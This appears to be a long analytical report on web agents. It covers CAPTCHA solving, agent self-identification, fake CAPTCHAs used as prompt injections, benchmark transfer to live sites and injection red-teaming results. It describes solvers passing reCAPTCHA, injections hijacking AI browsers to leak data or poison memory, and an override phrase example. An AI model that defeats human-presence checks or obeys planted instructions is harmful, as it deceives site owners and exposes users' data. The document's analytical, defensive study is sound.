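Luo and colleagues write that solving CAPTCHAs autonomously "must become a core capability" for agents to be deployable on the real web. They reason that somebody who may buy two tickets may also ask an assistant to buy them, and that an assistant that can't get past the login page is of little use.

The opposing view considers the website's interests. Although Song and colleagues built a CAPTCHA benchmark, they describe a CAPTCHA as making access conditional on evidence that a human is present. They call it a "human-substitution boundary" in workflows that services deliberately protect against automation. By that description, an agent that passes has given the site false evidence, even if its user has an honest purpose. OpenAI has an interest on both sides because it sells agents and, according to its *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT*, also uses CAPTCHAs to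 keep bots and spam off its own service.

Much of the disagreement is about what a CAPTCHA is for. If a ticket seller only wants to stop bulk buying, an agent buying two seats for one fan does no harm, and blocking it is a mistake. If the seller wants a person to view the page, for instance because it sells advertising there, the same purchase violates the spirit of its terms of access. The agent can't tell from the puzzle which of these the seller intends, and the seller can't easily distinguish the fan's agent from one of a reseller's thousand.

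Asking the user doesn't resolve this, because the user can't give permission on the seller's behalf. OpenAI's confirmation rule still has some value, since it keeps the user in control and makes one person responsible for the decision. Having the user solve the CAPTCHA comes closer to respecting the seller's wishes, but the agent then resumes in a session that the site treats as human. A reseller would need a person to solve the CAPTCHA in every session, which would still make bulk buying more expensive, though the CAPTCHA would no longer show that a person was doing the buying.

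The case for letting an agent solve CAPTCHAs on its own is therefore weakest on sites that plainly forbid agents and strongest on sites whose owners would welcome the customer but can't recognise the agent. On the second kind of site, a way for agents to identify themselves would help much more than better puzzle-solving.

### Agents that identify themselves

*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several such schemes. Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol, lets an agent cryptographically sign each request it sends to a website. The site checks the signature to identify the agent or the company it belongs to. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on this for shopping, letting merchants recognize a registered agent, link it to a customer and control the payment. Google has extended reCAPTCHA to accept identity signals from agents and then estimate their intent from their behavior, for example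 to distinguish a personal assistant from a fleet of ticket-reselling bots.

With a scheme like this, the ticket seller could admit a known agent, limit it to two seats per customer, and keep the CAPTCHA for everyone without a signature. OpenAI offered website owners something similar for ChatGPT agent, with a guide to adding the agent to a site's list of permitted visitors.

The schemes depend on cooperation. A reseller has no reason to identify its bots, so a site still needs some defence against unsigned traffic. Signing lets an honest agent request access without pretending to be human, but a site can also use the signature to turn the agent away, which gives some developers a reason not to sign.

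Xu and colleagues raise a different objection. A signature establishes who sent a request but not what sent it, since a person, a simple script and a capable agent could all hold the same credential. They propose a reverse CAPTCHA that admits agents and excludes both people and simple scripts. The visitor has to read a scenario in ordinary language, work out the right order in which to contact a series of web addresses, and carry information from one round to the next. It has to finish within a time limit $\tau$ such that

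$$T_{\text{AI}} \ll \tau \ll T_{\text{human}}$$

where $T_{\text{AI}}$ and $T_{\text{human}}$ are the times that an agent and a person would need. In their preliminary tests, Xu and colleagues used real agents but simulated the people with a model of human reading and reaction speeds.

This might suit a forum that wants only agents as members. It is of little use to a ticket seller, which needs to know who is responsible for the purchase, and a reseller's agents would pass easily. The design also rewards an agent for quickly following a stranger's written instructions to contact a series of addresses, with no time to consult the user. Many injection attacks are designed to induce the same behavior, so if such checks became common, agents would have more trouble telling a legitimate test from an attack.

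### What makes a fake CAPTCHA dangerous?

The pop-ups tested by Zhang, Yu and Yang were much less effective when the attacker had to guess the user's request. An attacker who imitates a CAPTCHA doesn't need to know the request. A human check is plausible whether the user wants a concert ticket, a flight or a tax form, so one design would suit them all.

It is less clear whether that makes agents obey. The virus warning in the same experiments also suited any task, but agents clicked on it in nine steps out of ten in one setting and almost never in another. Results that vary this much don't support a single estimate. A fake CAPTCHA might mislead agents more often than a virus warning because agents have to get past real CAPTCHAs during legitimate tasks, but that is a conjecture.

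OpenAI's rule that text on a page can't grant permission doesn't distinguish a real CAPTCHA from a fake one, because both are text on a page. An agent that ignored all such text would never get past a login. The rule has to mean that the agent may follow an on-screen instruction when doing so serves the user's request and stays within what the user has allowed. To apply it, the agent has to judge whether it really needs to solve the puzzle to reach the page the user wants.

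An agent can sometimes recognize a fake CAPTCHA by what it asks for. The CAPTCHA types in Open CaptchaWorld and HLL need only clicks, drags, held buttons and typed answers, all on the page itself. An agent therefore has good reason to stop if a supposed human check asks for a password, a file download or a terminal command. This test misses fakes that ask only for a click, as many real CAPTCHAs do, even though one click can start a download or open another site.

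Automatic filters may not help much either. Google offers developers a detector that scans screenshots for hidden hostile instructions and blocks the agent when it finds any. The detector is off by default, and Google's example of a hostile instruction is a command to ignore previous instructions. A fake CAPTCHA can be fully visible and contain no such command.

An agent that always pauses at a CAPTCHA doesn't need to know whether it is real. Claude Code's rule would stop the agent at a genuine puzzle, at a convincing imitation and at a fake login page behind it. But each pause interrupts the user, and the policy works only if the agent recognises the box as a CAPTCHA. It also leaves the judgement to someone who may be no better at it. In the test by Chen, Ma and colleagues, people followed phishing links as often as the worst of the Browser-Use agents. A user who has already approved twenty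 real puzzles that week may not look closely at the next one.

### Does skill at CAPTCHAs go with resistance to attack?

Open CaptchaWorld and HLL have no attacker, while WASP and RedTeamCUA run on private copies of websites that have no need for CAPTCHAs. Comparing the same models across such tests is possible but crude. Four of the models in Open CaptchaWorld also appear in WASP's results:

| Model | CAPTCHAs solved (Open CaptchaWorld) | Diverted by attacks (WASP) | Attacks completed (WASP) |
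|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5.0% | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0% | 53.6% | 3.6% |

o1 and GPT-4o have almost identical CAPTCHA scores but the highest and lowest diversion rates of the four models. A poor CAPTCHA score therefore doesn't by itself predict how easily an attack diverts an agent, though four models are too few to tell whether there is a weaker relationship. Each CAPTCHA score is also based on about 20 puzzles, and the agents used different frameworks in the two tests.

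The newer Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on HLL than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on Open CaptchaWorld. In RedTeamCUA, it also began to obey only half of the attacks it met, compared with about nine in ten for the older model. Neither improvement necessarily caused the other, since Anthropic has trained its models both to operate screens and to resist injection.

Agents that are better at CAPTCHAs could have either higher or lower attack success rates. CAPTCHA skill could raise the rate by helping an agent finish attacks it has begun to obey. Training an agent to distrust unexpected boxes could lower the rate and, if the training is clumsy, lower Pass@1 too. An agent that has learned to check who is asking before it acts might do well on both tests. Which effect dominates will depend on how the developer trained the model, so neither score can substitute for the other.

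A direct test would show agents genuine and fake CAPTCHAs that look alike, on pages where the context reveals which is which, after the user has given permission to solve real ones. A simple score would be

$$J = P(\text{solves}\mid\text{genuine}) - P(\text{obeys}\mid\text{fake})$$

An agent that solves 90% of the genuine puzzles and obeys 30% of the fakes scores 0.6. An agent that solves every puzzle and obeys every fake scores zero, as does one that refuses them all. Testers would have to report requests for the user's help separately, because an agent that asks for help every time avoids the fakes without learning to recognise them.

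## Do CAPTCHA scores carry over to live websites?

Most CAPTCHA benchmarks score only the submitted answer, but commercial CAPTCHA systems also assess the visitor who submits it. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, September 2026) describes how Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used system, does this. Before showing any puzzle, reCAPTCHA checks the visitor's browser, cookies and browsing history and gives the session a reputation score, a process called risk scoring. A visitor with a high score gets a checkmark immediately after clicking "I'm not a robot", while a visitor with a lower score has to select pictures, sometimes several sets in a row.

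Another version, reCAPTCHA v3, analyses behaviour in the background, without a checkbox, and gives the website a score between 0.0 (highly suspicious) and 1.0 (very likely human). The website's owner decides which score is high enough and can show a picture puzzle to visitors who score lower. Many visitors therefore never see a puzzle, and two websites that use the same system may treat the same agent differently.

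| Part of a live check | How it can affect an agent |
|---|---|
| Network reputation | An internet address with a history of abuse raises suspicion before the agent does anything |
| Browser characteristics | Automation software can leave recognisable signs |
| Cookies and account history | A new browser profile has neither, so it earns little trust |
| Mouse movement and timing | Suspicious movements can count against a correct answer |
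| Time limits | A reCAPTCHA session expires after about two minutes without a submission |
| Repeated challenges | A correct answer may only lead to another puzzle |

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* reports that agents can still be detected because they click too precisely and react at unnaturally regular intervals. Roundtable didn't measure how often the detectors it compared would wrongly flag people. According to Roundtable, benchmarks leave out these signs of automation because data about behaviour, devices and networks is hard to package so that other researchers can rerun the test. HLL's trace validation covers only the record of clicks and drags.

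Suppose a website lets an agent through without a puzzle on a share $v$ of visits, shows a puzzle on a share $c$, and blocks the rest. If the agent gets past the puzzle with probability $s$, then

$$P(\text{through}) = v + c\,s$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 40% of the puzzles it is shown. When it runs in its user's own browser, a site lets it through without a puzzle on 70% of visits and shows it a puzzle on the other 30%, so it gets through 82% of the time. When it runs in a new cloud browser, the site blocks 20% of visits outright and shows a puzzle on the rest, so it gets through 32% of the time. Even an agent that solves 90% of puzzles would get through only 72% of the time from the cloud browser. Real sites do block agents outright, as they did on about a tenth of Avenir-Web's tasks.

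### Which puzzles does a visitor meet?

A benchmark that weights all puzzle types equally ignores how common each one is. MirrorCAPTCHA, presented in 2026 at ACL, a conference on language technology, was designed to correct this. It starts from 2,095 websites in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and sorts the CAPTCHAs into 18 clusters. It then estimates how often a visitor would meet each cluster using random walks, in which a simulated visitor keeps following randomly chosen links. Pages that many others link to therefore count for more.

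The estimates serve as weights in a frequency-weighted pass rate:

$$P_w = \sum_{i=1}^{18} f_i\,p_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{18} f_i = 1$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of puzzles of type $i$ that the agent passes, and $f_i$ is that type's share of all encounters. The weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two types, and four encounters in five are with distorted text:

| | Distorted text | Sliders | Plain average | Weighted average |
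|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 80% | 20% | – | – |
| Agent A | 90% | 30% | 60% | 78% |
| Agent B | 60% | 80% | 70% | 64% |

Agent B has the higher unweighted average, but agent A would solve more of the puzzles that visitors encounter. The two agents would tie if distorted text made up 62.5% of those puzzles.

Every Browser-Use agent scored zero on the same six CAPTCHA types, which limits the plain average to 67%. Weighting each type by how often agents encounter it would change that limit to 90% if the six types made up a tenth of encounters, or 50% if they made up half.

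The weights also have limitations. People don't follow links at random, and they often go straight to the login and checkout pages where a CAPTCHA is most likely. Websites that block crawlers may be missing from Common Crawl, though their owners are probably among those most concerned about bots. Risk scoring may give an agent in a signed-in browser fewer puzzles, or a different mix, than an anonymous visitor.

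A weighted score is also less precise than a plain average. Zhang and colleagues report 1,000 test puzzles in MirrorCAPTCHA, or about 56 per type if the types are equally represented. If one type made up half of all encounters, those 56 puzzles would determine half the score. For an agent that solves about half the puzzles, the margin of error would be roughly 7 points either way, compared with 3 for a plain average.

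### From generated puzzles to vendors' puzzles

Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, built the Halligan test set to test a solver, also called Halligan, that runs on GPT-4o. The set's 26 puzzle types come from commercial services used on popular websites. However, the set is a copy that runs on the researcher's own machine and never contacts a live website or CAPTCHA provider, so an agent's score depends only on solving the puzzles.

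Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, used the set to test whether training on artificial puzzles carries over to real ones. They trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL models on generated puzzles of seven types and named the resulting models ReCAP. On 1,000 new puzzles from the same generator, training raised one model's success rate from 29.7% to 81.0% and the best model's from 39.3% to 84.2%, compared with 59.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and 56.8% for GPT-5.4.

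That lead disappeared on the Halligan set, which ReCAP hadn't seen in training. The table gives the most successful ReCAP version, the same model before training, and the two closed models, both of which have since had successors. Where a provider has several types, the figure is the average over them (all figures are percentages):

| Provider or product | Types | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B, before training | ReCAP-32B, after training |
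|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google reCAPTCHA | 1 | 77 | 9 | 36 | 74 |
| hCaptcha | 1 | 70 | 67 | 62 | 63 |
| Amazon | 1 | 56 | 53 | 23 | 27 |
| FunCaptcha | 7 | 55 | 68 | 52 | 51 |
| Arkose Labs | 5 | 29 | 27 | 7 | 35 |
| GeeTest | 4 | 27 | 32 | 10 | 26 |
| Yandex | 2 | 38 | 39 | 42 | 44 |
| Tencent | 1 | 48 | 77 | 37 | 39 |
| Baidu | 1 | 16 | 31 | 0 | 22 |
| MTCaptcha | 1 | 42 | 58 | 56 | 73 |
| BotDetect | 1 | 50 | 68 | 78 | 72 |
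| Lemin | 1 | 4 | 25 | 0 | 12 |
| All types | 26 | 41 | 46 | 31 | 43 |

ReCAP-32B gained 45 points on the generated puzzles but only 11 on the providers' puzzles. Across the four versions Chen and colleagues trained, 12% to 27% of the gain carried over.

The gains were largest where the new puzzle resembled one from training. ReCAP-32B was trained on sliders and on picture grids modelled on reCAPTCHA, and its score rose from 16% to 80% on GeeTest's slider and from 36% to 74% on reCAPTCHA. Similar training puzzles didn't always help, though. Training on icon selection raised its score on the generated version of that task from 71% to 96%, but its score on GeeTest's icon puzzle fell from 19% to 15%. Overall, its score rose on 19 of the 26 puzzle types, fell on 6 and stayed level on one. With about 100 puzzles per type, several of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

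Weighting each CAPTCHA type by how often it appears on live websites would probably put GPT-5.4 ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, because so many websites use reCAPTCHA. Gemini has the higher unweighted average over the 26 types, but reCAPTCHA has a weight of less than 4% in that average. GPT-5.4 solved 77% of reCAPTCHA puzzles and Gemini solved 9%. GPT-5.4 would have the higher score if reCAPTCHA made up more than about 11% of the puzzles a visitor meets, with the other 25 types sharing the rest equally.

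Chen and colleagues' results also make it possible to check whether an imitation predicts performance on the puzzle it imitates:

| Model | Imitation picture grid | reCAPTCHA | Imitation slider | GeeTest slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 77% | 38% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 9% | 80% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8% | 36% | 14% | 16% |
| ReCAP-32B | 77% | 74% | 100% | 80% |

Half of the eight pairs agree to within three points, and the other half differ by 20 to 48 points. Judging only by the imitation scores, a reader would have wrongly expected GPT-5.4 to fail most of reCAPTCHA's grid puzzles and Gemini to pass most of GeeTest's slider puzzles. Even when an imitation tests the right skill, differences in picture quality, layout or tolerance can change the result.

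Even repeated tests on the same hosted puzzles can give different results. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* reports that Halligan solved 1,577 of its 2,600 puzzles, or 60.7%. When Chen and colleagues ran the released software, it averaged about 39%. They don't explain the 22-point difference, which is larger than the gap between any two models in the bottom row of the provider table.

Small differences in grading could account for some of the discrepancy. More than a quarter of Halligan's original failures were near misses, such as one wrong character in a code, a slider a few pixels off or a count off by one. A small change in the strictness of the check would reclassify many of these.

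### Measurements on live services

Teoh and colleagues also tested Halligan on puzzles from the live web. Over 30 days it solved an average of 70.6% of unseen puzzles, about ten points more than on their hosted set. The puzzles came through CAPTCHA farms, services that pay people to solve puzzles for customers. Since the customer's browser normally deals with the website, this result probably shows how well Halligan solves current puzzles rather than whether it can pass the whole check.

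Sivakorn and Gottlieb measured how often their solver passed the whole reCAPTCHA check in 500 live sessions on demonstration pages and real login pages. The solver runs free image-recognition models on an ordinary laptop. They used new browser profiles with no Google account so that reCAPTCHA would show puzzles rather than let the solver through based on reputation. The solver could attempt up to 20 puzzles per session, and it passed 463 of the 500 sessions (92.6%).

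It was much less accurate on saved reCAPTCHA puzzles, solving 58% of those with nine separate pictures and 43.5% of those with one photograph cut into sixteen squares. Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute the better live result to leniency, because reCAPTCHA may accept answers that their own grading rejected. For example, it may accept a selected square that shows only the rider when the instruction is to find motorcycles.

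Repeated attempts probably matter more. The 500 sessions included 2,931 puzzles, so only 16% of the puzzles ended with a checkmark. If each puzzle had an independent 16% chance of earning a checkmark, a solver allowed 20 attempts would pass about 97% of sessions, slightly more than this solver did. The median successful session took three puzzles and 57 seconds. A site that cut visitors off after three puzzles would therefore still have admitted the solver in at least 46% of the sessions.

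The 16% also shows that the live system was harder to pass than the saved puzzles. Either the solver made more mistakes live, or reCAPTCHA often presented another puzzle after an acceptable answer. Sivakorn and Gottlieb favour the second explanation, at least for the failed sessions, which typically ran to the limit of 20. But they also report that the solver passed 99.5% of sessions with only separate-picture puzzles and 88.4% of those with only divided photographs, which suggests ordinary errors. The two causes are hard to separate because reCAPTCHA might give more divided-photograph puzzles to visitors it rates as suspicious.

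Sivakorn and Gottlieb also tried Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, through the Claude Code assistant. On saved puzzles it was more accurate than the free models, solving 95.5% of the separate-picture type and 50.5% of the divided photographs. On reCAPTCHA's live demonstration page, it passed sessions that needed only one simple puzzle but often ran out of time on longer ones. It averaged 38 seconds on separate-picture puzzles and 84 seconds on divided photographs, and reCAPTCHA expires after about two minutes. Every failure in this small trial was a timeout, and the assistant had selected the right squares each time. The free models were more reliable in longer sessions, despite their lower accuracy, because they classified each puzzle in under a second.

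*COGNITION* (2025), which tested seven models on 18 types of real-world CAPTCHA, considers response time, cost and a limited number of retries as well as accuracy. HLL allows 20 minutes per puzzle, so it can show whether an agent can find the answer, but not whether it would do so before a live session expired.

These results all apply to one kind of visitor and one period. Halligan and the September solver are purpose-built programs, and the September solver also took steps to look less automated, which a standard shopping agent wouldn't normally do. Providers also change their puzzles. According to the United Nations University article *CAPTCHAs Losing Ground to AI*, hCaptcha claimed in February 2026 that its challenges "evolve in lockstep" with AI. If that is true, a score on a saved copy of hCaptcha may soon apply to a puzzle the company no longer uses.

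### Inferring failure and inferring success

A low benchmark score does not reliably predict that an agent will fail on a live site. The September solver got more than half of the saved sixteen-square puzzles wrong but still passed most live sessions that included puzzles of that type. A live site may also give the agent a different puzzle or none.

Failure on a CAPTCHA benchmark is more likely to carry over to a live site when the cause would be the same there. If a framework can't perform a drag, its agent will fail at any slider, no matter how often it tries. A score of zero doesn't establish such a cause. GPT-5.4 solved none of the roughly 100 GeeTest Gobang puzzles in the Halligan set. This result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.6%, and at that rate an agent with 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

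If agents usually solve a puzzle in a benchmark, a site owner can reasonably conclude that the puzzle alone won't keep them out, since an attacker can choose the fastest solver, prepare the browser and try again. But a high score doesn't show that a particular user's agent will get through a live site. The agent may be too slow, its clicks may look automated, its network address may have a poor reputation, or its developer may have instructed it to stop and ask the user.

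Benchmark rankings carry over to live websites only under similar conditions. The agent that solves more puzzles in a benchmark is the better choice for a site if both agents would use the same browser set-up, face roughly the same mix of puzzles and finish within the time limit. Otherwise, a user may gain more by running the weaker agent in a browser that the site already trusts.

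## Do injection scores carry over to deployed agents?

Most injection benchmarks test a model in a framework that the researchers assembled. Customers use a finished product, which surrounds the model with detectors, permission settings and confirmation prompts, and is exposed to whatever attackers have planted on the sites it visits. A high attack success rate in tests is good evidence that attackers can mislead the model in such a product, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that they can't, because it depends on who wrote the attacks, how many tries they had, and what other safeguards were in place.

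### What the developers report

When VentureBeat compared the large developers in June 2026, Anthropic had published the most detail about injection and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's figures have since changed a good deal. The system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, gives separate results for agents that operate a desktop and those that operate a browser.

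In the desktop test, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. It had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. In the browser test, the attacks came from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, with 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded against models with extended thinking, with the number of scenarios broken at least once in brackets:

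| Model | Desktop, no safeguards | Desktop, with detectors | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4) | 1.46% (4) | 0.93% (9) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4) | 0.46% (3) | 29.7% (71) | 0% (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |

The detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, inspect what a web page or tool returns before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic ran the browser test in its Claude Cowork product, which always has at least the detectors on. The column without safeguards therefore describes the models in a setup that customers can't use.

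A low injection success rate on the desktop doesn't guarantee one in the browser. Injections succeeded against Mythos 5 in fewer than 1% of attempts on the desktop but in nearly 30% in the browser. The desktop test is also small, with only 14 scenarios. Injections succeeded against Opus 5 in one of them. If the 14 were a random sample of possible attacks, the true share of scenarios in which injections can succeed could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 34%. Even the auto mode results, which showed no successful injections, are compatible with a true share of up to 2.8%.

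Comparing attack success rates in system cards from different months can be misleading. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate of 8.0% without safeguards, from an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The newer Opus 4.8 had a rate of 31.5%, but the attacks were different, so the increase doesn't show that the model got worse. In desktop tests of Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. With 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which would correspond to 11 and 8 broken scenarios out of 14. If the scenarios stayed the same, the number broken in tests of Anthropic's models fell from 11 to one in about half a year.

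OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one average for all indirect injection, without separate figures for browsers and desktops. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks. An average over all attempts can't show whether the remaining successes were spread across many scenarios or concentrated in a few where a persistent attacker could succeed every day. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) adds that such percentages measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in use.

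### Attacks written by outsiders

Public competitions supply attacks that the developers didn't write. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran for four weeks in March and April 2025. Participants attacked 22 models from eight developers without knowing which model they faced. The agents had simulated tools, and participants could type to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several of the developers sponsored the competition.

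In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) report on a later competition that covered only hidden instructions. They kept up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and harmful behaviour, which produced a benchmark of 2,679 attacks on 41 behaviours in tool use, coding and computer use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, Gray Swan has continued the competition, with six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

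Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 uses 1,130 attacks from one of these rounds, across 28 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders wrote the attacks, but Anthropic ran the test and published the comparison with its competitors, so the result isn't independent evidence the way one from Gray Swan or a government institute would be. Claude ran without extra safeguards and the other companies' models ran as the public gets them, so the set-up didn't obviously favour Claude.

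The selection of attacks is a bigger problem. Anthropic chose attacks that had worked on many of the models in the competition, and no attacker targeted the newer models specifically. Attackers did target Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Anthropic warns that its results aren't comparable. In earlier system cards, Anthropic also reported on live contests in which participants attacked the latest model directly. The contest for Opus 5 was still in preparation when its card came out.

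The three versions of GPT-5.6 appear both in OpenAI's own tests and in Anthropic's comparison:

| Model | OpenAI's tests, average attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The order is exactly reversed. Anyone choosing by OpenAI's figures would pick Luna, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol. Part of the reversal could come from the different numbers of attempts, because a model whose weaknesses are spread over many scenarios does worse as the attempts add up. Results for the Claude models are also inconsistent. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are about equally vulnerable to Gray Swan's attacks, at 5.9% and 5.5%, but in Anthropic's browser test the rate for Opus 4.8 is 34 times the rate for Sonnet 5. Tests that predict each other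 this badly are unlikely to predict precisely how often attacks will succeed against customers' agents.

### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

A developer can train on old attacks without intending to cheat. Dziemian and colleagues withheld most of the attack texts from the public but gave each participating developer all the data on attacks against its own models and against open-weight models. Sharing the data was sensible because it helps developers fix weaknesses. But a model trained on those attacks will also do better on similar ones in the benchmark, even though it may be no better at resisting a new kind.

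The same doubt applies to OpenAI's 99.79%. OpenAI trained Astra to resist attacks from GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent, and also used GPT-Red to test Astra. For its jailbreak tests, in which a user tries to get forbidden help from the model, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It doesn't mention doing this for the injection tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Astra's familiarity with the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces.

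Old tests also stop distinguishing good models from better ones. Anthropic has retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which grew out of the 2025 competition, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests for the same reason. Opus 4.8 was one of the last models Anthropic tested on Agent Red Teaming, and red-teamers still attacked it successfully in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios. The two tests cover different settings, so the benchmark's age may not fully explain the difference, but its near-perfect scores did not show that prompt injection was solved.

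The designers of a defence usually test it on existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) got past published defences with stronger attacks adapted to them. They also ran a competition for human attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents with tools, using 10 models and five defences. A human attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, a stricter rule than for the automated attacks. The top seven prizes totalled $14,600, much less than a real attacker could gain from access to people's bank accounts.

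Anthropic cites this work as its reason for using adaptive attackers, but the attackers in its tests adapt to different degrees. In the coding test, Shade attacked new models using what it had learned on earlier ones. In the desktop test, the attacker optimised directly against the test cases. Anthropic also points out that its tests favour attackers, who normally don't know exactly how a customer has set up the agent and who risk detection with every attempt. A test can therefore overstate the danger from an ordinary attacker and understate it from one who has bought the product and practised on it.

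### From a success rate to a user's risk

The formula for repeated attempts at a CAPTCHA, $1-(1-p)^n$, also gives the chance that at least one of $n$ hostile encounters succeeds, if each succeeds independently with probability $p$. With a success rate of 1%, the chance over 100 encounters is 63%. At the single-attempt rates for Gray Swan's attacks, the chance over 100 encounters would be 18% for Opus 5 ($p$ = 0.2%) and 96% for GPT-5.6 Sol ($p$ = 3.1%).

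The published results show that repeated attempts in tests are far from independent. Another set of figures comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports how that model did on a Gray Swan benchmark with 1, 10 and 100 attempts:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, reported |
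|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, desktop, no safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The last row has the simplest explanation. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and all of them were in the same scenario. An attacker there got through about once in 13 tries, while 2,600 attempts in the other scenarios achieved nothing. In general, if scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$ and the average over $m$ scenarios is $\bar p$, then

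$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]\le 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

With more than one attempt, the two sides are equal only if every scenario is equally easy to break. Otherwise, the formula with a single average rate overstates how often repeated attempts succeed, and the error is larger when the weaknesses are concentrated in a few scenarios.

A user's encounters differ somewhat from repeated attempts at one scenario. A hundred different attacks on unrelated sites would be closer to independent, but attackers copy what works, so a hundred encounters might all involve the same text. If the agent either always obeys that text or never does, the chance of at least one success is 1%, rather than the 63% expected if the encounters were independent.

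Copying an attack also changes how the harm is distributed. Suppose a million users each meet one attack, and the success rate is 1%. If the outcomes are independent, about 10,000 users become victims. If one copied attack works on either everybody or nobody, there is a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of a million. The expected number of victims is the same, but a developer would need to prepare for the second case very differently. Anthropic warns of this risk, because a single planted instruction on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

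Attackers also differ in skill. Benchmarks built from competitions contain attacks that have already worked against at least one system, so these attacks are probably better than most of those people plant on websites. But a criminal can test an attack on a private account and publish it only once it works, and then the benchmark's average success rate no longer applies. Success rates also change over time, since the developer may block an attack once somebody reports it.

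The formula starts from hostile encounters, and most web pages are not hostile. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the agent always saw the attack. Suppose instead that an agent reads 20 pages a day and one page in 10,000 contains a competent attack. The agent would meet about 0.7 attacks a year. At a success rate of 1%, its user would face about a 0.7% risk of a successful attack each year. Across a million such users, there would still be about 7,300 successful attacks a year.

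The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. A survey of planted instructions on public websites could replace it with a measurement. The survey would need to weight pages by how often agents visit them, much as MirrorCAPTCHA weights its puzzles, and to separate attempts at theft from harmless instructions, such as a request that AI systems praise the site's products.

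### Flaws in products people use

Researchers started finding injection flaws in AI browsers, which have a built-in agent, almost as soon as the products appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, several researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could change what the agent did. Brave, which makes its own browser, had already disclosed a flaw in Comet, the browser from the AI company Perplexity.

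Akamai's *9 Best AI Browsers of 2025*, an article from a security vendor, describes two more attacks. In Comet, a single malicious link could lead the assistant to send an attacker data from connected services such as Gmail. In Atlas, an attacker could use a forged web request to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they could affect later sessions.

*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the security company LayerX bypassed the guardrails of Atlas, Comet and other AI browsers in June 2026. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious browser extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. Because the user has installed the extension, this attacker starts with much more access than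 someone who posts a comment on a forum. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge in a post on defending Atlas.

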